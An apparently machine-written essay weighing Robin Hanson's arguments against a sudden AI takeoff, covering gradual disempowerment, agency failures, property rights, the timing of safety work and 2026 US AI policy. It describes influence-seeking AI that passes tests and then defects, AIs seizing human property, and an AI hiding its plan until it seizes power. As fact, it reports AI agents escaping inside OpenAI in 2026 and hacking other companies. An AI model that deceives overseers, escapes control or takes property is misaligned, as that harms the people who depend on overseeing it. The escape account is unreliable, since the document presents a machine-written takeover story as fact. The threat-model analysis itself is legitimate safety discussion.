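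At first people notice when a measure has stopped tracking what they care about, and they choose a better one. As the economy gets more complicated, they need AI to find these faults, and they have to train that AI on measurable results too. Companies make more of their profits by manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces keep complaints down by suppressing them. People do get richer for a while, so they may never agree that anything has gone wrong. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Eventually human reasoning has little effect on where society is heading.

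Christiano also describes a more violent ending. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would do well in training and behave well in tests, because pleasing the people in charge is a good way to gain influence. They would remain useful until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack weakened the institutions that kept them in check. Many could then stop cooperating at about the same time, with each failure making others more likely. There might also be no visible crisis until a general gives an order and an automated army ignores it.

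Neither ending requires a leading project. Christiano thinks a messy economy full of AI systems would give the influence-seeking ones more ways to gain power.

The argument about measures assumes that AI remains much worse at helping people judge results than at producing them. If AI reviewers could reliably explain what other AI systems were doing, people could keep correcting the measures. The violent ending also requires that training produce influence-seeking systems and that tests miss them. Christiano found it very plausible that such systems would appear by default. He thought it possible, but less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried very hard to prevent them.

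### An economy that stops needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 percent of output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of output. This dependence protects people, but it is easy to overlook because they have never lived without it.

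AI could remove the need for human workers one job at a time. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, which speeds up the replacement. As people earn less, they have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people need. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do every task, so the early stages could look like a success.

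Governments would also need less from their citizens if they lived on taxes from AI companies. States that live on oil revenue are in a similar position, and they tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Automated police would remove another limit on state power, since human officers can refuse orders. The government could share out the tax revenue to keep people fed, but they would then be relying on a state that no longer needed their taxes or their cooperation.

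Culture has had a similar safeguard. A belief that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. AI systems could keep such a belief alive and spread it without needing healthy human communities.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are rich but have little say over the economy or the government, and a worse one, in which AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that no single agent or defining event causes this kind of loss of control, which makes it hard to know when to act or against whom.

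The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly every role, including those that give them political power, and on people failing to stop the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the second assumption. He argues that such accounts include feedback that speeds up society's slide towards disaster but none that slows it. He expects people to organise against AI and countries to adopt it at different speeds, so the trend could stop or reverse.

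This criticism is only partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance. They expect AI companies to use their wealth to influence politics, and AI-run security forces to make protest less effective. Resistance is strongest while people can still strike or refuse to serve, so it would have to come before the damage was obvious. Jedlička himself thinks the mere expectation of extremely powerful AI could cause major social conflict.

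### Dangers that grow as AI spreads

Hanson expects AI developers to stay close together and copy one another. Some dangers would be worse in that world than in one with a clear leader.

A developer that spends longer on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it can be careful only if it has a long lead. The faster the economy grows, the further behind a careful developer falls in a given time. Suppose half the world economy doubles every 25 years, as the whole does now, and the other half takes twice as long because it is being careful. After a year, the careful half still produces 49.7 percent of world output. If the doubling times are instead one month and two months, it produces only 1.5 percent.

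Competition can lead to catastrophe only if caution is expensive and customers don't value it enough to pay for it. Often they do value it. Airlines, for example, rarely compete by skipping maintenance, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators ground them. Competition is more dangerous when the harm falls mainly on people who aren't customers.

Wide access also helps people who want to do harm. The software engineer Ian Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, argues that cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure is a more serious worry than a rogue superintelligence. He is equally concerned that a few companies will use people's fears to keep the technology to themselves. If each of n groups has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the groups act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

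1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in 10,000, this probability is 0.05 percent a year for five developers and 9.5 percent a year for a thousand groups. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at computer security tasks, so a developer that restricts access to a dangerous ability delays its spread only briefly.

Misuse becomes catastrophic only if attackers can do enormous damage before defenders respond. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their software, which might be enough against hackers. Defense against an engineered virus is less certain, because defenders can't protect everyone's body as quickly as they can update a program.

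Many users could also come to depend on AI systems that all have the same fault. Suppose ten vital services, such as electricity and payments, each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, the chance that at least five fail in the same month is about one in 40 million. If all ten run on one model and always fail together, the chance is one in 100. Dividing the services as evenly as possible among three unrelated models reduces it to about one in 3,400.

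But models from different companies may be related, because developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's outputs. In early 2023 Microsoft's chatbot developed a hostile persona called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts entered later training data, and Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan worries about a similar problem in research, where ideas become more alike because everyone uses the same or similar models.

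The spillover that prevents one developer from getting far ahead can also spread a fault to all of them. The fault is catastrophic only if it stays hidden until many systems depend on the faulty technology and people can no longer do the work without AI. Regular small failures would reduce this risk by prompting people to find the fault or keep backups. Christiano worries that if people prevent small failures too successfully, they may get no warning from medium-sized ones.

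### Why Hanson expects institutions to cope

Hanson's main answer is that people already keep powerful organisations largely under control, even though firms, cities and nations are stronger than most individuals and, he would say, smarter. Outsiders rely on law, competition, social norms and politics, rather than approving every decision in advance or studying an organisation's motives in detail. People can sue a firm that harms them, stop dealing with it, or support politicians who will restrain it. Others may shun the firm too, and gain respect for doing so. Outsiders can also influence organisations as voters or shareholders, and small organisations survive alongside much larger ones. Hanson admits that these methods sometimes fail, as wars and revolutions show, but so far no organisation has destroyed the world.

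This is a good answer to the claim that people must fully understand a powerful system to restrain it. It works less well against *Gradual Disempowerment*, because every organisation so far has consisted of people. A company can't secretly poison a river unless some of its employees carry out the order, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. The judges, customers and voters who restrain the company are also people. If AI systems took over most of these roles, law and competition might still keep organisations in check, but they could do so for the benefit of other AI systems.

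Hanson gave Christiano a more specific answer in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019). Economists call people who are paid to work for someone else agents, and the people who hire them principals. An agent usually knows things the principal doesn't, so he can do a worse job or collect extra pay, called agency rent. Hanson finds it plausible that principals' losses grow in proportion to the value they get from their agents. Christiano's argument requires the losses to grow so much faster than the benefits that people end up far worse off. Hanson knew of no support for this in the very large literature on agency. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses they predict are still modest.

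His example is a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help managing a kingdom. He doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable advisers to choose from.

A child monarch's safety depends heavily on whether other powerful adults will stop an ambitious adviser. Henry III of England became king at nine and reigned for 56 years. Edward V became king at twelve in 1483, and within three months his uncle Richard, who was supposed to be protecting him, had taken the throne. Similarly, an agent's contract protects the principal only if somebody enforces it. If AI systems enforce it, humans need to be able to trust those systems too.

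Hanson also says that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more from their principals and from other agents, when results are harder to interpret, and when agents can coordinate more easily. Several of these conditions could apply to AI. For example, copies of one model might coordinate very easily. Christiano could therefore be right even if greater intelligence does not worsen agency problems by itself.

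Losses that grow slightly faster than the value AI produces can also become important after enough growth. Suppose AI produces one unit of value, people lose a tenth of it through agency failures, and the losses grow 2.5 times each time the value doubles. After nine doublings, people's benefit after losses has grown from 0.9 units to about 130. The tenth doubling cuts it by almost half, and after the eleventh, the losses exceed the value. The multiplier is made up, and people who notice large losses normally change their agents. But a long record of growing benefits would not rule out a disaster soon afterwards.

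Hanson also argues that every generation loses control of the world to the next. Old people can save enough to retire comfortably, but they no longer rule. He thinks keeping control over all future generations, whether biological or robotic, would be very hard and not obviously worth doing.

This argument is worth taking seriously for the milder outcome, in which people are comfortable but have little power. Whether that would be a catastrophe is partly a question of values. However, most parents hand over power gradually, over decades, to children whom they raised and who care about them. AI could take over while most of the people it replaced still had long lives ahead of them. The argument also gives no reason to accept the worse outcome, in which people can't afford to eat. Hanson relies on property rights to rule that out.

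### Whether property would protect people who no longer work or fight

In 2009 Hanson compared a future of vastly superior robots to a country where someone might retire. A retiree has few skills to offer and doesn't need her neighbours to share her values. She mainly needs them to obey the law and leave her savings alone. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that modest savings now could support many descendants later if property stayed secure. In a very fast economy, $1,000 might double every month and be worth about $4 million after a year.

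People with no savings would get nothing from this, and many others might own the wrong assets. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that the industrial revolution created new kinds of capital, such as factories and complex supply chains, and that industrialists who started with much less than the landowners quickly became richer than them. AI could also create new kinds of capital worth far more than most of what people own today.

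Even people who own the right assets will see their share of wealth shrink if they spend more of their gains than AI systems do. Suppose humans own 90 percent of all wealth and AIs own the rest. The AIs spend nothing, so their wealth doubles every month. Humans earn the same return but spend a fifth of it, so their wealth grows by 80 percent a month. Humans then own 72 percent of everything after one year, 42 percent after two and less than 2 percent after five. Nobody has stolen from them, and they are vastly richer than when they started. But the AIs hold nearly all the economic power, so humans remain comfortable only as long as the AIs respect their property.

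Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that if AIs owned property, they would have a reason to leave human property alone, even if humans did no work and couldn't defend themselves. He asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska, whose wealth, apart from federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other states could amend the constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks they don't mainly because nobody else's property would then be safe, so people would stop working and investing. The Bolsheviks ran into this problem when they nationalised industry and requisitioned peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921. Economic activity collapsed, and Lenin retreated within a few years.

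A rough calculation shows when that reason would be strong enough. Let h be the share of all property that humans own, and let q be the chance that an AI that joins in taking it later loses everything in the same way. If the AIs divide what they take in proportion to what they already have, each AI's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − h). Its expected wealth is therefore

(1 − q)/(1 − h)

times what it was before. Taking human property pays only if q is less than h. When humans own 2 percent of everything, a 3 percent risk of being next is enough to protect them. When they own 72 percent, the risk has to exceed 72 percent. People would therefore be in most danger while they were still rich but could no longer defend themselves. The calculation leaves out the costs of fighting and of damage to the economy, which would help to protect humans. It also ignores the possibility that they own something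 the AIs particularly want, such as land.

Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI can take everything alone, since it would have no reason to worry about being next. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at 5 to 10 percent. The argument also fails if the AIs can coordinate perfectly. He doubts they will, because they will have private information and find it hard to make binding promises.

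A more serious difficulty is that AIs might face only a tiny risk of being the next to lose their property, even without perfect coordination. They could take property only from humans, and the line between humans and AIs is an obvious place to stop. People destroy the homes of animals without expecting to lose their own. Assadi replies that AIs will differ from one another and will work with people in the same organisations, so there may be no clear line. He compares the situation to that of Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach, whose property is safe even though Amazon is far more sophisticated.

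But the ice cream seller has protection that humans might lack, because the people who run the courts know what it is like to be in his position. Retired and disabled people also keep their property without working or fighting, but those who enforce the law have parents and expect to grow old themselves. AI systems might not value law for the same reasons as people. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture summary, argues that people need law partly because they have limited memories, favour their friends and find it hard to coordinate. Agents without these limits have less reason to care about law.

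Assadi looks for cases in which a stronger society took everything from a weaker one and gained by it. The clearest is Tasmania, where rising seas had isolated the inhabitants for about 12,000 years. When British colonists arrived, there was no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The colonists killed many of the inhabitants and moved the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. Assadi thinks AI is less likely to treat humans this way if it develops gradually inside human society.

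The removal of the Cherokees is a more troubling case for his argument. They had treaties with the United States and had taken up more modern farming, but Andrew Jackson's administration still took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake for the United States, because it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and made later wars worse. But if so, the case shows that a stronger party may break its own rules even when keeping them would be in its interest. Humans would have little chance to recover if AI systems made such a mistake.

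AIs with enough political influence could also change the law instead of breaking it. They could tax human property heavily, or limit what its owners may do with it, while leaving their own property secure.

Another proposal, in Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety*, is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that humans and AIs would gain more from trading than from fighting. Assadi points out that this assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. The proposal therefore offers little to people who have nothing left to sell.

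Property rights could plausibly protect people who own growing assets, provided the transition is slow and there are many different AIs. They wouldn't protect people who own nothing, and those people would have to rely on the goodwill of governments or AI systems.

### Whether institutions could keep up

Most of Hanson's safeguards take time to work. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law, the world economy would grow by about 6 percent in that time at today's rate, but would become 256 times as large if it doubled every three months. At the faster rate, a regulator could finish an inquiry into a dangerous product long after companies had replaced it, even if no company had become especially powerful.

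Courts can apply general rules against theft or fraud to inventions that nobody had imagined when the rules were written. New dangers that need new rules are harder to handle. AI could also speed up courts and legislatures, but people would then give up more of the roles that make these institutions serve them. Hanson can therefore only partly answer the worry about speed by pointing to faster institutions.

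In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about whether AI will soon improve itself explosively, and whether developers should slow down to prevent it. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion. The dangers described above partly support him, because none of them requires an explosion, but an explosion would leave much less time to deal with them.

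Smith's evidence about an explosion is mixed. METR guessed in November that AI caused about 80 percent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each further gain takes more resources. They think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Even if AI improved very fast, the rest of the economy might change slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that such technologies transform society, but they reject treating AI as something like a separate species. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. He contrasts this pace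 with the view, common among people who expect superintelligence soon, that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

Narayanan observes that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release new software only moderately faster. He expects the same in most office jobs, because nobody can specify the work between tasks well enough to hand it to AI, so people will still have to do it. He thinks this human bottleneck helps people stay in control, as long as they keep enough points where they can check what AI is doing. He also warns that fully automated AI research could remove the bottleneck.

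The need to wait for people would be a strong safeguard if it lasted, because AI could not double the economy in months under that constraint. But competition gives every firm a reason to remove it wherever AI can do the work well enough. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, institutions may have decades to adapt, but then Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every month is badly wrong. In the economy Hanson forecasts, people would have to respond to new dangers within weeks or let machines do it for them.

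## What the argument implies for safety work and regulation

Hanson concludes that if no project can suddenly overtake the world, most work on controlling AI can wait, and the companies that build and use AI should do most of it. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) gives the example of a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm and ignored its investors could do more damage, but Hanson compares this to a coup by human managers, which mostly hurts the firm's owners. Cars, planes and nuclear plants can also hurt bystanders, so for these he relies on owners having enough liability insurance to cover the harm.

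### The case for waiting

Hanson expects people to get much better at controlling AI once they can see how particular systems do particular jobs. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said it would have been crazy for people in the year 1000 to build up fields of research on nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, quotes a later post in which he wrote that people in 1500 could do little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century.

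Waiting also gives people more to spend, because they can invest the money in the meantime. At 5 percent interest, a dollar becomes about $130 in a century but only $1.28 in five years, so this reason to wait is much stronger if AI is a century away than if it is five years away.

The lumpier AI progress is, the less warning people get. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it will arrive in a single step that is equally likely in any year, it has a 1 in 200 chance of arriving next year, which Hanson told AI Impacts might be high enough to justify acting now. If it requires a great many small steps, it almost certainly won't arrive next year, and people will see it coming.

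He does want a few people to keep track of the problem and tell everyone else if it gets close. But he worries that the public will learn to ignore later warnings if there are too many early ones.

### When Hanson expects human-level AI

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson gave a median estimate of 2150, the most specific date he has given, and said he was "pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years". The article is undated, but he mentions GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as being in the news, so he probably wrote it around 2022. He had left graduate school in 1983 because impressive demonstrations convinced him that human-level AI was near. After nine years in AI research, he distrusted such demonstrations.

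In *AI is Acceleration*, his latest dated statement, from February 2026, he wrote that recent events hadn't taught people much about the social effects of future AI. He thinks most worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI might only bring sooner, so he sees less point in studying AI in particular. He gave no year for human-level AI, and when a reader raised the question of timing, he answered that he had made no claim about it.

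Hanson has suggested watching the share of the world's income spent on AI. In 2022 he put AI's contribution to the economy below 5 percent and called it minor. Anthropic's revenue is still a tiny fraction of that, but if it kept growing as fast as it did in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone would pass 5 percent in about three years. Such fast growth probably can't last that long, but a small share today doesn't guarantee decades of warning.

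### Reasons for urgency without a local takeoff

The computer engineer Wei Dai drafted a reply to Hanson in 2017 and published it in 2019. His *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* gives four reasons to work on alignment, or making AI systems share human values, even if no single AI takes over. Property rights may fail once AIs are far more capable than people. AIs that share human values may cost more to design and run, so they may never catch up if other kinds come first. AIs could also gain control of the economy slowly by their own standards but quickly by human ones. Finally, superintelligent AIs might use propaganda or clever philosophical arguments to change what people believe and want, which secure property rights would not protect anyone against.

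The point about cost is the most direct challenge to waiting, because it implies that people may be unable to replace the first successful designs. A commenter answered that developers will make their systems controllable anyway, since an AI that ignores instructions is useless. That seems right for faults that customers notice. But the same commenter thought full alignment was a different and probably much harder problem.

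Hanson replied to Dai that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, and much less on how long they have, so people could save their money until they saw signs of trouble, then spend heavily. Several commenters doubted this. One guessed from experience with software that output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. If so, a job that takes 100 people ten years would need ten billion people to finish in two. The guess is too pessimistic for problems that one small team can solve with a single breakthrough, because each extra team adds another chance of success. However, a lot of research has to happen in sequence, so money can't fully make up for a late start.

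Dai added that the field lacked talented researchers more than it lacked money. Funders who save for later may find nobody to hire.

Another commenter made an argument that applies even to people who think Hanson is probably right. A gradual transition will attract more money as the danger becomes obvious, so today's money may do more good if people spend it on preparing for a sudden one. Suppose spending on safety would grow tenfold in a gradual transition, and each dollar would then do a tenth as much good. If p is the probability of a local takeoff, preparing for one is the better use of a dollar today when

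p > (1 − p)/10

which is true above about 9 percent. If spending would grow a hundredfold, the threshold falls to about 1 percent, which was Hanson's upper limit in 2008. The calculation assumes that people can prepare equally well for both cases, and Hanson would deny that anyone can do much about a design nobody has seen.

### Whether the waiting is over

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that people today know as little about controlling advanced AI as people in 1500 knew about controlling modern weapons. But it argues that nobody in 1500 was a decade or two away from building something far more intelligent than themselves that could kill everyone. Hanson disputes nearly all of this description of AI, so the argument doesn't refute him. The claim that such AI is a decade or two away is much easier to defend now than when he first told people to wait.

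People also now have the concrete systems he wanted them to wait for. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reviews a year in which some of these systems got out of control. AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that the incident was much worse than the first announcements implied.

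Hanson could fairly say that researchers can learn more from these agents than they could have worked out in 2008. But the incident counts against his taxi example, because other companies suffered from OpenAI's loss of control and the public found out late. Hanson also expects a firm to notice trouble through its revenue. A commenter on the LessWrong reply objected that an AI planning to seize power wouldn't behave badly enough to cost its owner money until it had succeeded.

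Acting late could be very harmful if AI research speeds up. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30 percent, up from about 15 percent. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports Korinek's warning that such automation could set off a growth explosion within three years. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law would have to start by the end of 2026 to have one in force by the end of 2028.

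Some economists who expect slow change also want action now. Jones thinks weak links could hold back growth for decades, but he still wants people to put resources into reducing the risk of AI catastrophes such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases. In 2019 Hanson advised outsiders to be wary when people whose work depends on a cause ask for more money for it. Korinek and Jones now work for Anthropic, although Jones had finished his paper before the company approached him. Their employment is a good reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

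### Different rules for different kinds of progress

If one developer might suddenly pull far ahead, governments need to watch the few companies large enough to do it, and to act beforehand. They could inspect large training runs, require strong security against theft, and test models before developers use them internally.

Such rules achieve much less if dangerous abilities are already widespread. In the earlier example of a thousand groups that might each cause a catastrophe, making the five largest perfectly safe only reduces the total yearly risk from 9.52 to 9.47 percent. Broad liability, competition policy and resilience (society's ability to withstand attacks and repair the damage) would then matter more. Rules for the leaders would still be worth having if they delayed the spread long enough for others to prepare.

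Liability works well for cars and planes because insurers can afford to pay for a crash. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but an owner worth $100 billion has an expected loss of only $100 million, so the owner has far too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could pay, and nobody can sue after human extinction.

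Hanson also wants workers to insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs to AI. He has proposed splitting investments such as global index funds into two claims, one that pays out if the share of people in work collapses within ten years and another that pays out if it doesn't. Workers would buy the first claim and investors the second. Exactly one of them pays out, so whoever splits the investment takes no risk. The insurance could help many people in an economy-wide takeoff, but it would be worthless if one AI seized everything.

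Hanson argues in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that people who fear giant AI firms should first remove the rules that help technology firms grow large. He mentions incentives to form patent pools, in which companies combine their patents, and taxes and regulations that apply to trade between firms but not to work inside them. He also cites the lack of common-carrier rules, which make a company serve all customers on similar terms, and the fixed costs of complying with regulation. For example, a $10 million safety audit would cost Anthropic about 0.015 percent of its annual revenue at its recent rate, but would cost a start-up with $20 million in sales half its revenue.

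This is good advice if progress is widely shared, but some of it could backfire otherwise. Making it easier to compete with the leaders creates more places where a local takeoff could begin. A common-carrier rule would reduce a developer's lead by stopping it from keeping its best model to itself, but it would also give attackers access to that model.

Hanson opposes some safety laws for a reason separate from his case against a local takeoff, so a person can accept that entire case and still want these laws. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that capitalist competition among AIs will produce cultures that sustain themselves better than human culture now does. He fears that laws forcing AIs to follow human culture would prevent this. A commenter asked why humans would want such AI cultures, when the obvious way for those cultures to adapt is to cut humans out.

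### What the US measures assume

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

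These measures make most sense if a few companies reach dangerous abilities first and the danger begins when they release their models. In 30 days officials can test what a model can attack and warn the people who need to defend themselves. That helps prepare for abilities that will soon spread, but it gives little protection against a local takeoff, because the developer can use the new model for its own research throughout those 30 days. A company that keeps its best model internal, as people at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed doing, has no release date to trigger officials' access.

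On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, names six that agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could examine models that a company keeps internal, so the accord is better suited to the danger of one developer pulling ahead than pre-release access is. How well it works will depend on whether the standards cover unreleased models and the use of AI in AI research.

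The accord places its costs on companies that can easily afford them, which largely avoids Hanson's objection about small firms. But it leaves out foreign developers such as Moonshot, whose open-weight models are only months behind. Rules for six American companies can therefore delay but not prevent the spread of dangerous abilities.

Some recent efforts prepare for that spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that the US government and eight technology companies are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Better encryption protects people regardless of who attacks them. Mowshowitz thinks the large lead held by American companies with closed models makes new AI abilities less frightening, because it gives others time to upgrade.

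A large lead is dangerous even if the leading companies keep their AI under control. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Myerson (2026) warns that AI could concentrate global power enough to undermine political institutions unless people strengthen the local foundations of those institutions. Auditing whether a company controls its AI does not limit what the company may do with it.
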